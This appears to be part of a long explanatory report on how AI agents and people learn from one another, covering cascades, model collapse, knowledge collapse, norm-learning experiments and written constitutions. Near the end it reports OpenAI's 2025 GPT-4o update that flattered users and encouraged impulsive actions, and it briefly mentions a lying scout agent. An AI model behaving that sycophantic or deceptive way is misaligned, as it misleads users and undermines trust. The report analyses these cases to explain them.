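Lazer and Friedman found a similar benefit in a 2007 simulation of agents searching for solutions to a hard problem. Well-connected groups improved faster, but they settled on a solution too early and did worse in the long run than groups in which information spread slowly. Derex and Boyd tested people in 2016 with a game that required combining earlier discoveries. Members of fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best and became too alike. Partly connected groups kept a variety of solutions and combined them into complex ones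 that no fully connected group found.

Limiting connections between learners doesn't always help. In Mason and Watts's 2012 search game, which He and colleagues later gave to language models, the better-connected groups of people did better. Limited connection seems to help most when a problem has solutions that look good but don't lead to better ones, or when separate discoveries need time to develop. It always slows the spread of good solutions, and probably of warnings too. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread to 26% of agents when neighbours mostly knew one another and 34% when links were random, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance.

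Separating agents does little about mistakes that all copies of a model share. Reducing those mistakes requires different models, or at least agents with different information. The case for mixing models rests mostly on theory so far, since Hashemi and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both used groups that ran on a single model. Models trained on similar text may also share many errors. Mixing models can even lower accuracy if it means replacing a strong model with weaker ones. Three fully independent models that are each right 65% of the time reach only 72% by majority vote, while a single stronger model might be right 80% of the time.

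Agents can also work alone before they confer, which prevents cascades only if the group counts their first answers. Hussain and Nielbo's models had all answered alone first, and many still gave up correct answers after seeing what their peers thought. Working separately also means that several agents duplicate the work of making the same discovery, which Park and colleagues' teams avoided by sharing each step. In the example of the flats, a vote before discussion would be unanimous and wrong, because every agent starts with more evidence for the worse flat. The agents in that case have to share facts as well as answers.

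A reputation system could let an agent trust some sources more than others, instead of trusting them all equally. Anthropic argues that human societies use reputations, courts and peer review for this, and that AI agents have no equivalent yet. It did not test a reputation system, but its experiment with the lying scout suggests how one could start. A listener could stop trusting any scout whose report two others had contradicted. That rule would fail if the liars outnumbered the honest scouts, and listeners would also stop trusting an honest scout who was the first to notice a change.

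An unearned reputation does harm. When Qu and colleagues gave one peer in a divided group a title such as "team leader", models changed 21% of their correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 16% without the title. Even a deserved reputation can lead everyone to follow its owner too soon. Reputation also depends on meeting the same source again. Developers can copy an agent or give it a new job at any time, so a good record may be weak evidence about the agent that now has that name.

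## What happens when people and models learn from each other's output

People publish text that a chatbot helped them write, developers collect some of it to train the next chatbot, and people then learn from that one too, so people and models keep learning from each other's new output. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler loop without people, in which models train on text that earlier models wrote.

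### Rare phrases disappear first

Suppose a phrase makes up 1% of a large corpus, and a developer trains a model on a random sample of 100 phrases. The chance that the sample misses this phrase is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If a phrase is missing from a model's training sample, a model that only reproduces what it has seen will never write it, and neither will any later model trained on its output. The phrase can return only through somebody who still uses it. A random sample of 1,000 phrases would almost certainly include one that makes up 1% of the corpus, but it would have a 37% chance of missing any given phrase that makes up 0.1%, and a language has many more of those.

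A phrase that survives the first sample can still be lost by chance in the next generation. If nothing comes in from outside, this continues until only one phrase is left, and a phrase that started at 1% has a 1% chance of being that one.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used the term "model collapse" for this kind of degeneration, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and accuracy. They tested it on a language model with 125 million parameters. Training on Wikipedia articles cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a replacement for the whole dataset, the next generation was trained on that replacement, and so on for nine generations.

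Later generations of models predicted real articles less well. More of their text was highly predictable, but they also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced, because each generation built on the errors of the one before. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data, predictions worsened only slightly.

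### Keeping the old data

Developers rarely throw away all the data they have collected. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of updating the data in each generation. One replaced the old data with newly generated data, and the other added the generated data to the old.

They worked out the difference for linear regression. Count the squared error from fitting one batch of data as 1. If each batch replaces the last, every generation inherits the earlier error and adds 1 of its own. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the collection. Its noise moves the fit a tenth as far and adds only a hundredth to the squared error. The total is then at most

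1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64,

however many generations follow.

Accumulating also gives later models more data, which alone might explain the benefit. The middle row of the table shows the results for a dataset that grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output.

| What each generation trains on | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output, same amount each time | 10 | 100 |
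| Latest model's output, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.5 | 1.6 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

Small language models trained on children's stories behaved much as the theory predicts. Their error rose when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data, but not when they accumulated it. For a model that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulated data. The faces it generated still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

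### A dispute that is partly about words

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on developers deleting all earlier data, which they consider unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. Languages with little text online are rare in the data, like the 1% phrase, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that their speakers may experience collapse earlier and more severely than others.

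New collections from the web mix human and generated text, and nobody can reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analysed this case for a model that estimates the centre and spread of a bell curve. In each round, the model refits to everything collected so far. Its estimates approach the truth if, and only if, the following product, added up over all rounds, grows without limit:

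(human share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole collection).

If the batches are equally large, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit, so any constant human share is enough, even 1%.

But the model may learn very slowly. If less than half of each batch is model-generated, the estimate of the centre improves at the best possible rate. If the human share h is below half, the squared error after t rounds shrinks only as 1/t^(2h). Halving the typical error takes four times as much data when all of it is human, and about a thousand times as much when only 10% is human. A developer could therefore avoid collapse in Turgeman and Tirer's sense and still gain almost nothing from collecting more data.

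*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), however, constructs cases in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulate, though it describes these cases as artificial. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a proof that a model can fail to improve as its dataset grows even when only 0.1% of the data is generated. That proof doesn't contradict the proofs that error stays bounded, because it defines collapse differently.

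Generative models have kept improving while generated text has spread across the web, so the prediction that they would soon become useless looks wrong. There is better evidence for the loss of rare content and the slowdown in learning, and the remedies for them aren't always available. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), published methods assume that developers control the training loop, know which model wrote the text, or have labels that show which examples are right.

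### Who supplies the fresh text

These studies assume that developers can simply collect new human text. Le starts from the question of who produces that text, and combines model collapse and Rogers' paradox in one equation. An earlier section used the same analysis for its results on people who ask a model instead of finding things out themselves.

Take any piece of knowledge, such as a rare word or somebody's address. Let φ be the chance that fresh human text supplies it to the next model, σ the chance that copying from the last model preserves it, and u the chance that it changes between generations. The share q of such pieces that a line of models holds then follows

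q_next = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q,

and settles at

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u)).

If fresh text supplies 30% of the pieces and copying preserves 90%, the models end up holding 81% of the pieces when nothing changes, and 75% when 5% of them change in each generation. Without fresh text, the share falls to zero unless copying is perfect and nothing changes.

A model that copies imperfectly doesn't get the answer, while one that copies correctly can still have an answer that used to be right if the world has since changed, as in Rogers' paradox.

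Le tested imperfect copying with simple models trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* to predict each word from the two before it. Words outside the 1,000 most frequent counted as rare.

| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words left after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |

Chance alone, calculated much as for the 1% phrase, predicted all four results to within a percentage point.

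To test how models handle changing facts, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained a small language model on sentences about where they lived. In each generation, 30% of the text was new. Some lines of models restarted from the same pretrained model each generation, while in others each model continued training from its predecessor. When nobody moved, the restarted models gave the correct city for 19% of the people and the continued models for 65%. When 40% of the people moved between generations, these figures fell to 12% and 28%. The continued models also gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, compared with 8% for the restarted ones. Continued training helped models retain facts, but many of those facts went out of date when people moved.

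Developers usually filter generated text before training on it, but in a test with Wikipedia text, an obvious filter made the loss of rare words much worse. Keeping the half of the output to which the model assigned the highest probability preserved 5% of the rare words, compared with 57% for a random half. Rare content is unlikely by definition, so a filter that favors likely text removes it.

Le then calculates how much fresh text the models need when people can choose between asking a model and finding things out for themselves. If copying is perfect, the fresh share of the corpus, f, settles at the share of individual learners in Rogers' model, which is about 12% when 5% of facts change per generation and finding out lowers a person's payoff by 0.3. When models publish text directly, they dilute what people write. If models write a share s of the corpus, the share of people who must find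 things out for themselves rises to f/(1 − s), which is about 25% when models write half the corpus and 61% when they write four fifths. Once models write more than about 88% of the corpus, asking them is no longer worthwhile.

These figures assume that developers train the next model on whatever people write, without choosing the better-informed sources.

### Knowledge collapse

In Le's analysis, people either find out a fact or don't. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) instead model people who choose how much effort to put into learning. A good decision in their model needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, which everyone shares, and context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, which matters to one person. Learning produces both kinds at once, but people learn for their own case and add to general knowledge only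 as a by-product.

The AI in the model gives advice only about the individual case. The better its advice, the less people gain from studying their own case, so they study less and add less to shared knowledge. Nobody takes that loss into account, because each person's contribution is negligible.

General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision, meaning 1 divided by the variance of people's estimates, let E be the precision that one generation's learning adds, and let D be the variance that change in the world adds. Then

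1/X_next = 1/(X + E) + D.

With D at 0.05 and E at 1, X stays at 4, because 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI advice halved E and E then stayed constant, X would fall to about 2.9. In the model, though, E falls further. General knowledge makes it useful to study one's own case, so people learn even less as X falls.

Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When X is small, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of ε, people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is 6 and X falls to a quarter of its value, they cut their effort to 1/64, less than the 1/16 needed to hold X steady. If ε is 2, they cut it only to 1/4, and X recovers. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4.

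Below that line, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it at any finite accuracy. Above it, a community can end up with a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on where it starts. Once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, the community always ends up with none. In both cases, people are best off with moderately accurate advice.

Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, concludes that regulators could suspend such AI until knowledge recovers and then permanently cap its accuracy. It also recommends better ways of pooling what people learn, which always helps in the model.

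Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the model identifies a real harm that people ignore, but raise five objections to the model. The most serious is that nobody has measured the elasticity of learning with respect to its reward. An elasticity of 4 would be very high, because a 10% fall in the reward would cut learning by about a third. Doctors and lawyers probably respond much less, because they have licences and reputations to protect.

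Another objection is that AI can create general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated this in an extension of the model where machines supply a constant flow of general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge can then no longer fall to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. But this flow doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. If the systems that give better advice also make more discoveries, general knowledge could grow as they improve. Similarly, in a second extension, where better AI also pools human knowledge better, the pessimistic result holds only if pooling doesn't improve too quickly.

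Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model leaves out new kinds of skill that AI may create, and that no developer has a reason to make its own product less accurate. Finally, they point out that Socrates feared writing would weaken memory, and that later alarms of this kind mostly proved wrong. This history is weaker evidence, as they partly concede, because AI can do people's reasoning for them, whereas writing stored it.

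### Fewer questions in public

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. As Kallel and El Louadi report, a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Ratings of the remaining posts hardly changed, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so ChatGPT replaced more than the trivial questions.

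In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) fitted a model of a shared archive to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that additions from language models rose after the release and additions from people fell.

Stack Overflow lost a quarter of its activity, but programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis. This is still a loss for the public, though an AI company that trains on its users' chats might lose nothing. Neither finding shows that people know less.

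Simulations can't settle what happens when people and models learn from each other's output. In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same equations to produce steady improvement, a stable balance and decline by changing the parameters, which they did not fit to data.

### A small bias that comes back larger

Experiments can measure parts of the loop directly. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot ran several with 1,401 people for *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one, 50 people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" 53% of the time, which was slightly too often. A neural network trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time. Because the people's answers were noisy, the network could predict them better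 by choosing the more common answer more often.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the network disagreed, compared with about a tenth when another person did. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted, from 50% "sad" at the start to 56% later. When people learned from other people, the bias did not grow significantly.

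The effect depended on what the AI had learned. In a task where people judged the direction of moving dots, those who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the new participants' answers, so the experiment covers only one round of feedback and doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing.

### Beliefs that become hard to correct

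A feedback loop can also make people too sure of what they already believe. Suppose a hundred people each measure the same thing once, equally well, and a chatbot averages their results. The average should have the weight of 100 measurements. Each person then combines the chatbot's answer with their own measurement, as if the two were independent, and reports the result with a weight of 101. If the chatbot also treats these hundred reports as independent, it gives its new average a weight of 10,100, although there are still only 100 measurements.

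Another hundred measurements should count as much as the first hundred and move the estimate halfway towards their own average. Instead they move it about 1% of the way, because the loop counts the old evidence many times over. Everyone here still uses their own evidence, unlike in an information cascade, where people ignore theirs.

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that language models entrench beliefs when people and models learn from each other's output. In their simulations, groups could become confident in a false belief when people and the model placed enough trust in each other. They also analysed WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The variety of ideas in it fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

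The hypothesis predicts this, but other explanations are possible. A new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring different tasks. The data also show what people typed to a chatbot, which may not be what they believe.

Updating models more slowly may help. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds its answers back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data will reliably improve learning across different environments. Collins and colleagues found little harm in frequent updates, but people in their simulation could see whether an answer worked. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues also find that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

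### Better stories that resemble one another

Even when AI helps each person who uses it, the group can lose variety. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who could get one idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than unaided stories.

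Each writer therefore has a reason to use the AI even if readers end up with less variety. The experiment had only one round, and nobody trained a model on the stories.

Later work has mostly found the same narrowing. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed an earlier set of experiments and found that ideas were significantly less varied with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons. Asked to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, nine people who used ChatGPT came up with the same name independently, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

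Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in an experiment that ran over several rounds. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, more than 800 people thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT, or from both. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection, although the individual ideas were no more creative. The AI's ideas added to those that people were already copying from one another. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers had not seen anyone else's ideas, so the AI introduced a common source that those writers lacked. That may explain the difference, but no experiment has yet compared the two arrangements directly.

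### Why Go players got better

The clearest case of people improving by learning from machines comes from the board game Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen.

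The quality of human play in Go had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of such moves improved.

A program did the scoring, so a player who had memorised the openings that programs play most often would also score higher. But such programs beat every human player, so the moves they play most often are good evidence of what wins. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, although the timing makes another cause unlikely.

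In Go, the final score decides who has won, regardless of what the players or the program predicted. The network that judged faces was trained only on the first participants' answers, and nothing in that data revealed that they were biased. A program can even learn a game with a clear winner without human data. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which trained entirely on games against itself. The same closed loop causes model collapse in text, but the rules of Go supplied new information about which moves won. In mathematics, proof checkers supply new information about which proofs are valid.

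No such test exists for most writing. Where one does, verification can raise a model only to the level of the verifier, according to work that Le cites. In medicine or history, somebody still has to run the trial or consult the archive before an answer can be checked.

Go professionals also had to keep learning. They cannot consult a program during a tournament, so its advice helps only if they study it beforehand and understand it well enough to respond when an opponent departs from it. A programmer who asks a chatbot about a bug can test the answer by running the code, but doesn't need to understand why it works or post it where others could find it.

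## Learning a society's norms while they change

Norms depend on what people approve and disapprove of, whereas a Go move wins or loses whatever people think of it. When people's approval changes, the right answer changes too, and an AI system can't find it with a proof checker or a final score. The system has to learn it from people, either from stored judgements or by watching people who are still judging one another.

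### Ratings go out of date

Developers often store such judgements as ratings. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

Suppose a developer asked 10,000 people in 2019 whether a shop assistant may serve customers with a covered face, and 90% said no. By the spring of 2020, many shops expected assistants to cover their faces. If the developer then added 1,000 new ratings a month, 90% of them saying yes, it would take ten months for the yes ratings to equal the no ratings. Until then, a model that followed the majority would give the 2019 answer, and by the time its answer changed, the norm might have changed again.

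A developer who kept only the latest 2,000 ratings would see the majority change after about a month, but would have fewer ratings for unusual situations. The developer would also need to record which place each rating applies to, since one shop might require masks while its neighbour didn't.

Stored ratings may not record what the raters themselves think. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that a company can tell raters to apply its own rules, much as a judge instructs a jury. The ratings then record the company's norms at the time it gave the instructions.

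This matters little for norms that hardly change. A model trained on ratings from 2019 would still rate it as unacceptable for a shop assistant to insult a customer.

### Following the process instead of the list

In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, Gillian Hadfield argues that developers are wrong to treat norms as data they can extract from people and put into a model. Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, starts from how human groups cooperate. One person can spend the day collecting water while another picks berries, but only if both expect to share, so they need to be able to predict what the group will accept.

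Groups settle their norms through what Hadfield calls institutions, which for her include conversations around a fire as well as courts. Bystanders maintain these norms by criticising or excluding people who break them, so a newcomer should watch what people punish as well as what they do. Norms keep changing as a group's circumstances and membership change, so any list of them can become outdated.

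Hadfield wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the general ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. On her account, a system is aligned if it follows the community's processes for judging conduct, whatever norms those processes currently produce.

She gives the example of a model that has learned not to draw only white men, and applies the same rule when asked to draw German soldiers of 1943. A human designer would know that this request was different, or would ask whether the client was teaching history or staging a musical.

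An audience member asked whether people already carry a model of their society's norms in their heads, which ratings could extract. Hadfield agreed that they do, but said a system would still have to keep observing because the norms would change, giving mask-wearing during COVID as an example. She thus concedes that stored ratings can be a good starting point, but rejects the idea that training on them is enough.

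Watching people also takes time, and an agent may have to act immediately. Hadfield therefore proposes services that an agent could ask whether a community accepts an action. Juries of ordinary people would help supply the judgements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a version of this idea, called Model Specification Institutions, but warns that existing institutions may not adapt quickly enough to set them up.

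### How a norm can change overnight

Leibo and colleagues describe in more detail what a system would have to learn. They define a convention as behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before, and a sanction as anything that expresses approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A behaviour becomes a norm when people, even strangers, share a convention of sanctioning each other over it. So a norm depends on a habit of reacting, which people learn by seeing others react.

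Norms can change suddenly. People who privately dislike a norm may follow it because they expect disapproval if they stop, and each person who stops makes it easier for the next. Suppose a hundred office workers all dislike wearing ties. One will stop regardless of the others, a second will stop once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. After the first worker stops, the other 99 follow. But if the second worker waits for two people instead of one, nobody follows the first.

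The day before, a record of what people wore would have shown a hundred ties in either case. More such records would not have helped anyone predict which office was about to change. A system still observing the office could not have predicted the change any better, but it would have observed the change as it happened.

Leibo and colleagues also separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone. In a language model, developers can put an explicit norm in the prompt and change it in minutes. Implicit norms require changes to the network's weights, which are slow and expensive. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to people, who keep explicit norms in mind as they act and absorb implicit ones into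 long-term memory.

Their practical proposal is to give each community its own AI system, which would learn continually from its members' reactions to other people as well as to the system, so that it could learn from mistakes it hadn't made.

### Agents that have to be told off themselves

Current models are poor at learning from others' mistakes. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated place, such as a café or shop, with five to nine other agents. Each community had an invented norm, such as queueing in a zigzag, which nobody explained. A red X marked any agent that broke it. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks using whatever it had concluded about the norm, and it succeeded only if it never broke the norm.

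| Newcomer | Success in a familiar layout |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| People, best attempt at each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure is generous because it is the best of about four attempts at each norm (50 people each tried two of the 25 norms). But the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores shows that its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was.

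The models' beliefs improved over roughly the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms and seeing the red X. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being sanctioned, and dropped the belief only after receiving a red X itself.

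In a real care home, an agent like this would have to upset residents before it learned to avoid upsetting them. Training helped a little. A small model that had never succeeded before training reached 13.7% on new norms of a familiar type, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newcomer could tell a norm from a habit. Agents discussed difficult exam questions, and the established members shared their reasoning only with those who followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". They replied "No response." to anyone else. Newcomers that had only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with a strong model. They did much better with an added component that edited their messages to fit the community.

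But when individual members also had harmless quirks, the newcomers copied those too. Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave some members quirks that used up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers kept copying. With the strongest editing model, both their accuracy and their norm-following fell by more than half. The word limit may have caused some of that fall, since it also left less room for reasoning.

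Li and colleagues got a better result from a similar check. They gave every other agent an irrelevant habit, and GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm. But they used only the eight norms the model had already mastered, and a red X over the offender is much easier to interpret than silence.

The hidden norm in NormGym never changed, so even the best scores measure only how well a model can join a community with fixed norms. Neither experiment tested whether a model would notice that a norm it had learned no longer applied.

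### Bad norms, outnumbered groups and echoes

A system that learned norms perfectly would learn bad ones too. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people in slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. Hadfield accepts that there are terrible values in the world, but calls this a human problem that people have to solve through their institutions. She thinks it would be undemocratic for researchers to choose the good values and install them, and that such values wouldn't last.

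This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it doesn't help an agent already working in a community with cruel norms. Hadfield also wants agents to learn what they should punish, and in a slaveholding society such agents would have helped keep slavery in place.

Leibo and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the company that supplies the basic model remains responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, and communities adapt the rest. They admit that it will be very hard to decide which adaptations to forbid, such as an extremist network's chatbot that denies the Holocaust. Their solution also still requires someone to store some values in advance.

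A system may also learn the majority's norms at the expense of everyone else's. Drag queens joke among themselves with words that would be insults elsewhere, and automated filters often rate their posts as toxic. If 90% of a word's uses are insults and 10% are friendly, a system that gives the word a single label based on its most common use will be wrong about every friendly use, however much data it has.

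Giving each community its own system would deal with this case. But communities have minorities too, and Leibo and colleagues concede that people may find it hard to leave a group that includes their friends. They also expect too few members to correct a shared system, because everyone benefits from others' corrections. The system could then adopt the norms of the members who complain most.

The hardest objection to answer may be that a system can learn from its own influence. Suppose 60% of the people in an office open their emails with a first name and the rest use a surname. An assistant that always picks the more common form starts writing half of the emails. First names now open

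0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

of them, although nobody has changed their mind. If the assistant learns from all the emails, it will conclude that the norm has become stronger. New employees who copy what they see will then make it so.

Leaving out the assistant's own emails would correct the figure to 60% at first, but not after people had started copying the assistant. The developer would then need to compare the office with a similar one that had no assistant. The same kind of loop can entrench beliefs, as the previous section described.

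A member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions full of AI agents might drift away from human control. Hadfield replied that following institutions is different from taking part in them, and that people can still choose whether to let AI systems vote or sit on juries. That distinction is clear for juries but much less clear for everyday norms. The email assistant takes part just by writing emails, and Leibo and colleagues note that a chatbot already sanctions people whenever it refuses a request or challenges the request's premises.

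### Writing the values down

Developers can also write down the values they want in a document, train the model on it, and update the document from time to time. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is such a document for its general-access models. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

Anthropic published the first version of Claude's constitution in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. Claude had struggled to apply the earlier instructions to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). The new version therefore explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour, so that Claude can work out what to do in cases nobody foresaw. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may still not always match the document.

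Thirty-two months passed between the two versions. In many places, the norm of wearing masks in shops came and went in less time than that. But a broad principle can outlast such changes. A model that had learned to respect local health rules would have needed no new principle in 2020, only a way to look up the current rules.

Outsiders can also read a written statement, object to a particular sentence and compare one version with the next, which they can't do with values spread across millions of ratings. NormGym suggests that models follow a norm far better when somebody states it. But written statements only work for norms that people can put into words, and somebody has to notice when the wording is out of date.

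Hadfield objects that a constitution means little without institutions to settle what its general terms require. Courts, for example, have argued for centuries about what counts as due process. Anthropic both writes Claude's constitution and trains Claude to interpret it, so an outsider who disagrees has nowhere to appeal. Her complaint that AI constitutions are secret is weaker here because Anthropic published both versions, although readers still can't see exactly how it uses the text in training.

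### The update that flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it because the updated model was sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later.

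OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery back. The users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

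Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If user approval makes up 10% of the total reward, the honest answer easily earns more. If a change raises this share to 25%, the honest answer still earns more, because its weighted advantage on the main signal is 0.225 and the flattering answer's weighted advantage in user approval is 0.15. A second increase of the same size raises the share to 40%, and the flattering answer then earns more, with an advantage of 0.24 against 0.18. OpenAI has not published the real figures.

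The update scored well on stored test questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users had responded well.

Those results were less reassuring than they seemed, because the training had rewarded answers that users approved of and the trial then measured whether users approved. OpenAI was checking the update against the kind of evidence that had shaped it, much like the newcomer who checked a choice of restaurant by rereading the report that had led to it.

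The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials went well, and to take testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures still depend on users' reactions, but they keep OpenAI from relying on quick thumbs-up ratings alone.

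### Testing a system that won't stay still

ChatGPT learned from its users in batches. GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, and its weights did not change between them. OpenAI could recover quickly because it had kept the earlier model, so it could compare the two versions and restore the old one.

A model that adjusted its weights after every conversation would be harder to check than a fixed one. If a fixed model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such cases. That conclusion applies only to the version they tested. A later version may be almost identical, but the testers would have to show this, and a small change in average behaviour could hide a large change in some rare situation.

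Giving each of a thousand communities its own model, updated weekly, would require three million tests a week to get the same assurance for each version. Computers could run most of these tests, but the warning about GPT-4o came from experts who had spent time talking to it, and there aren't enough experts to do that for a thousand models every week.

Leibo and colleagues suggest separating learning from use. A system could learn a new norm immediately but not act on it until the updated version had passed stress tests, including tests against people trying to corrupt it, as users did with Tay. This gives testers a fixed version to examine. It also means the system keeps following the old norm while the tests run, even though it has learned the new one, which may be fine for a form of address but dangerous for a health rule.

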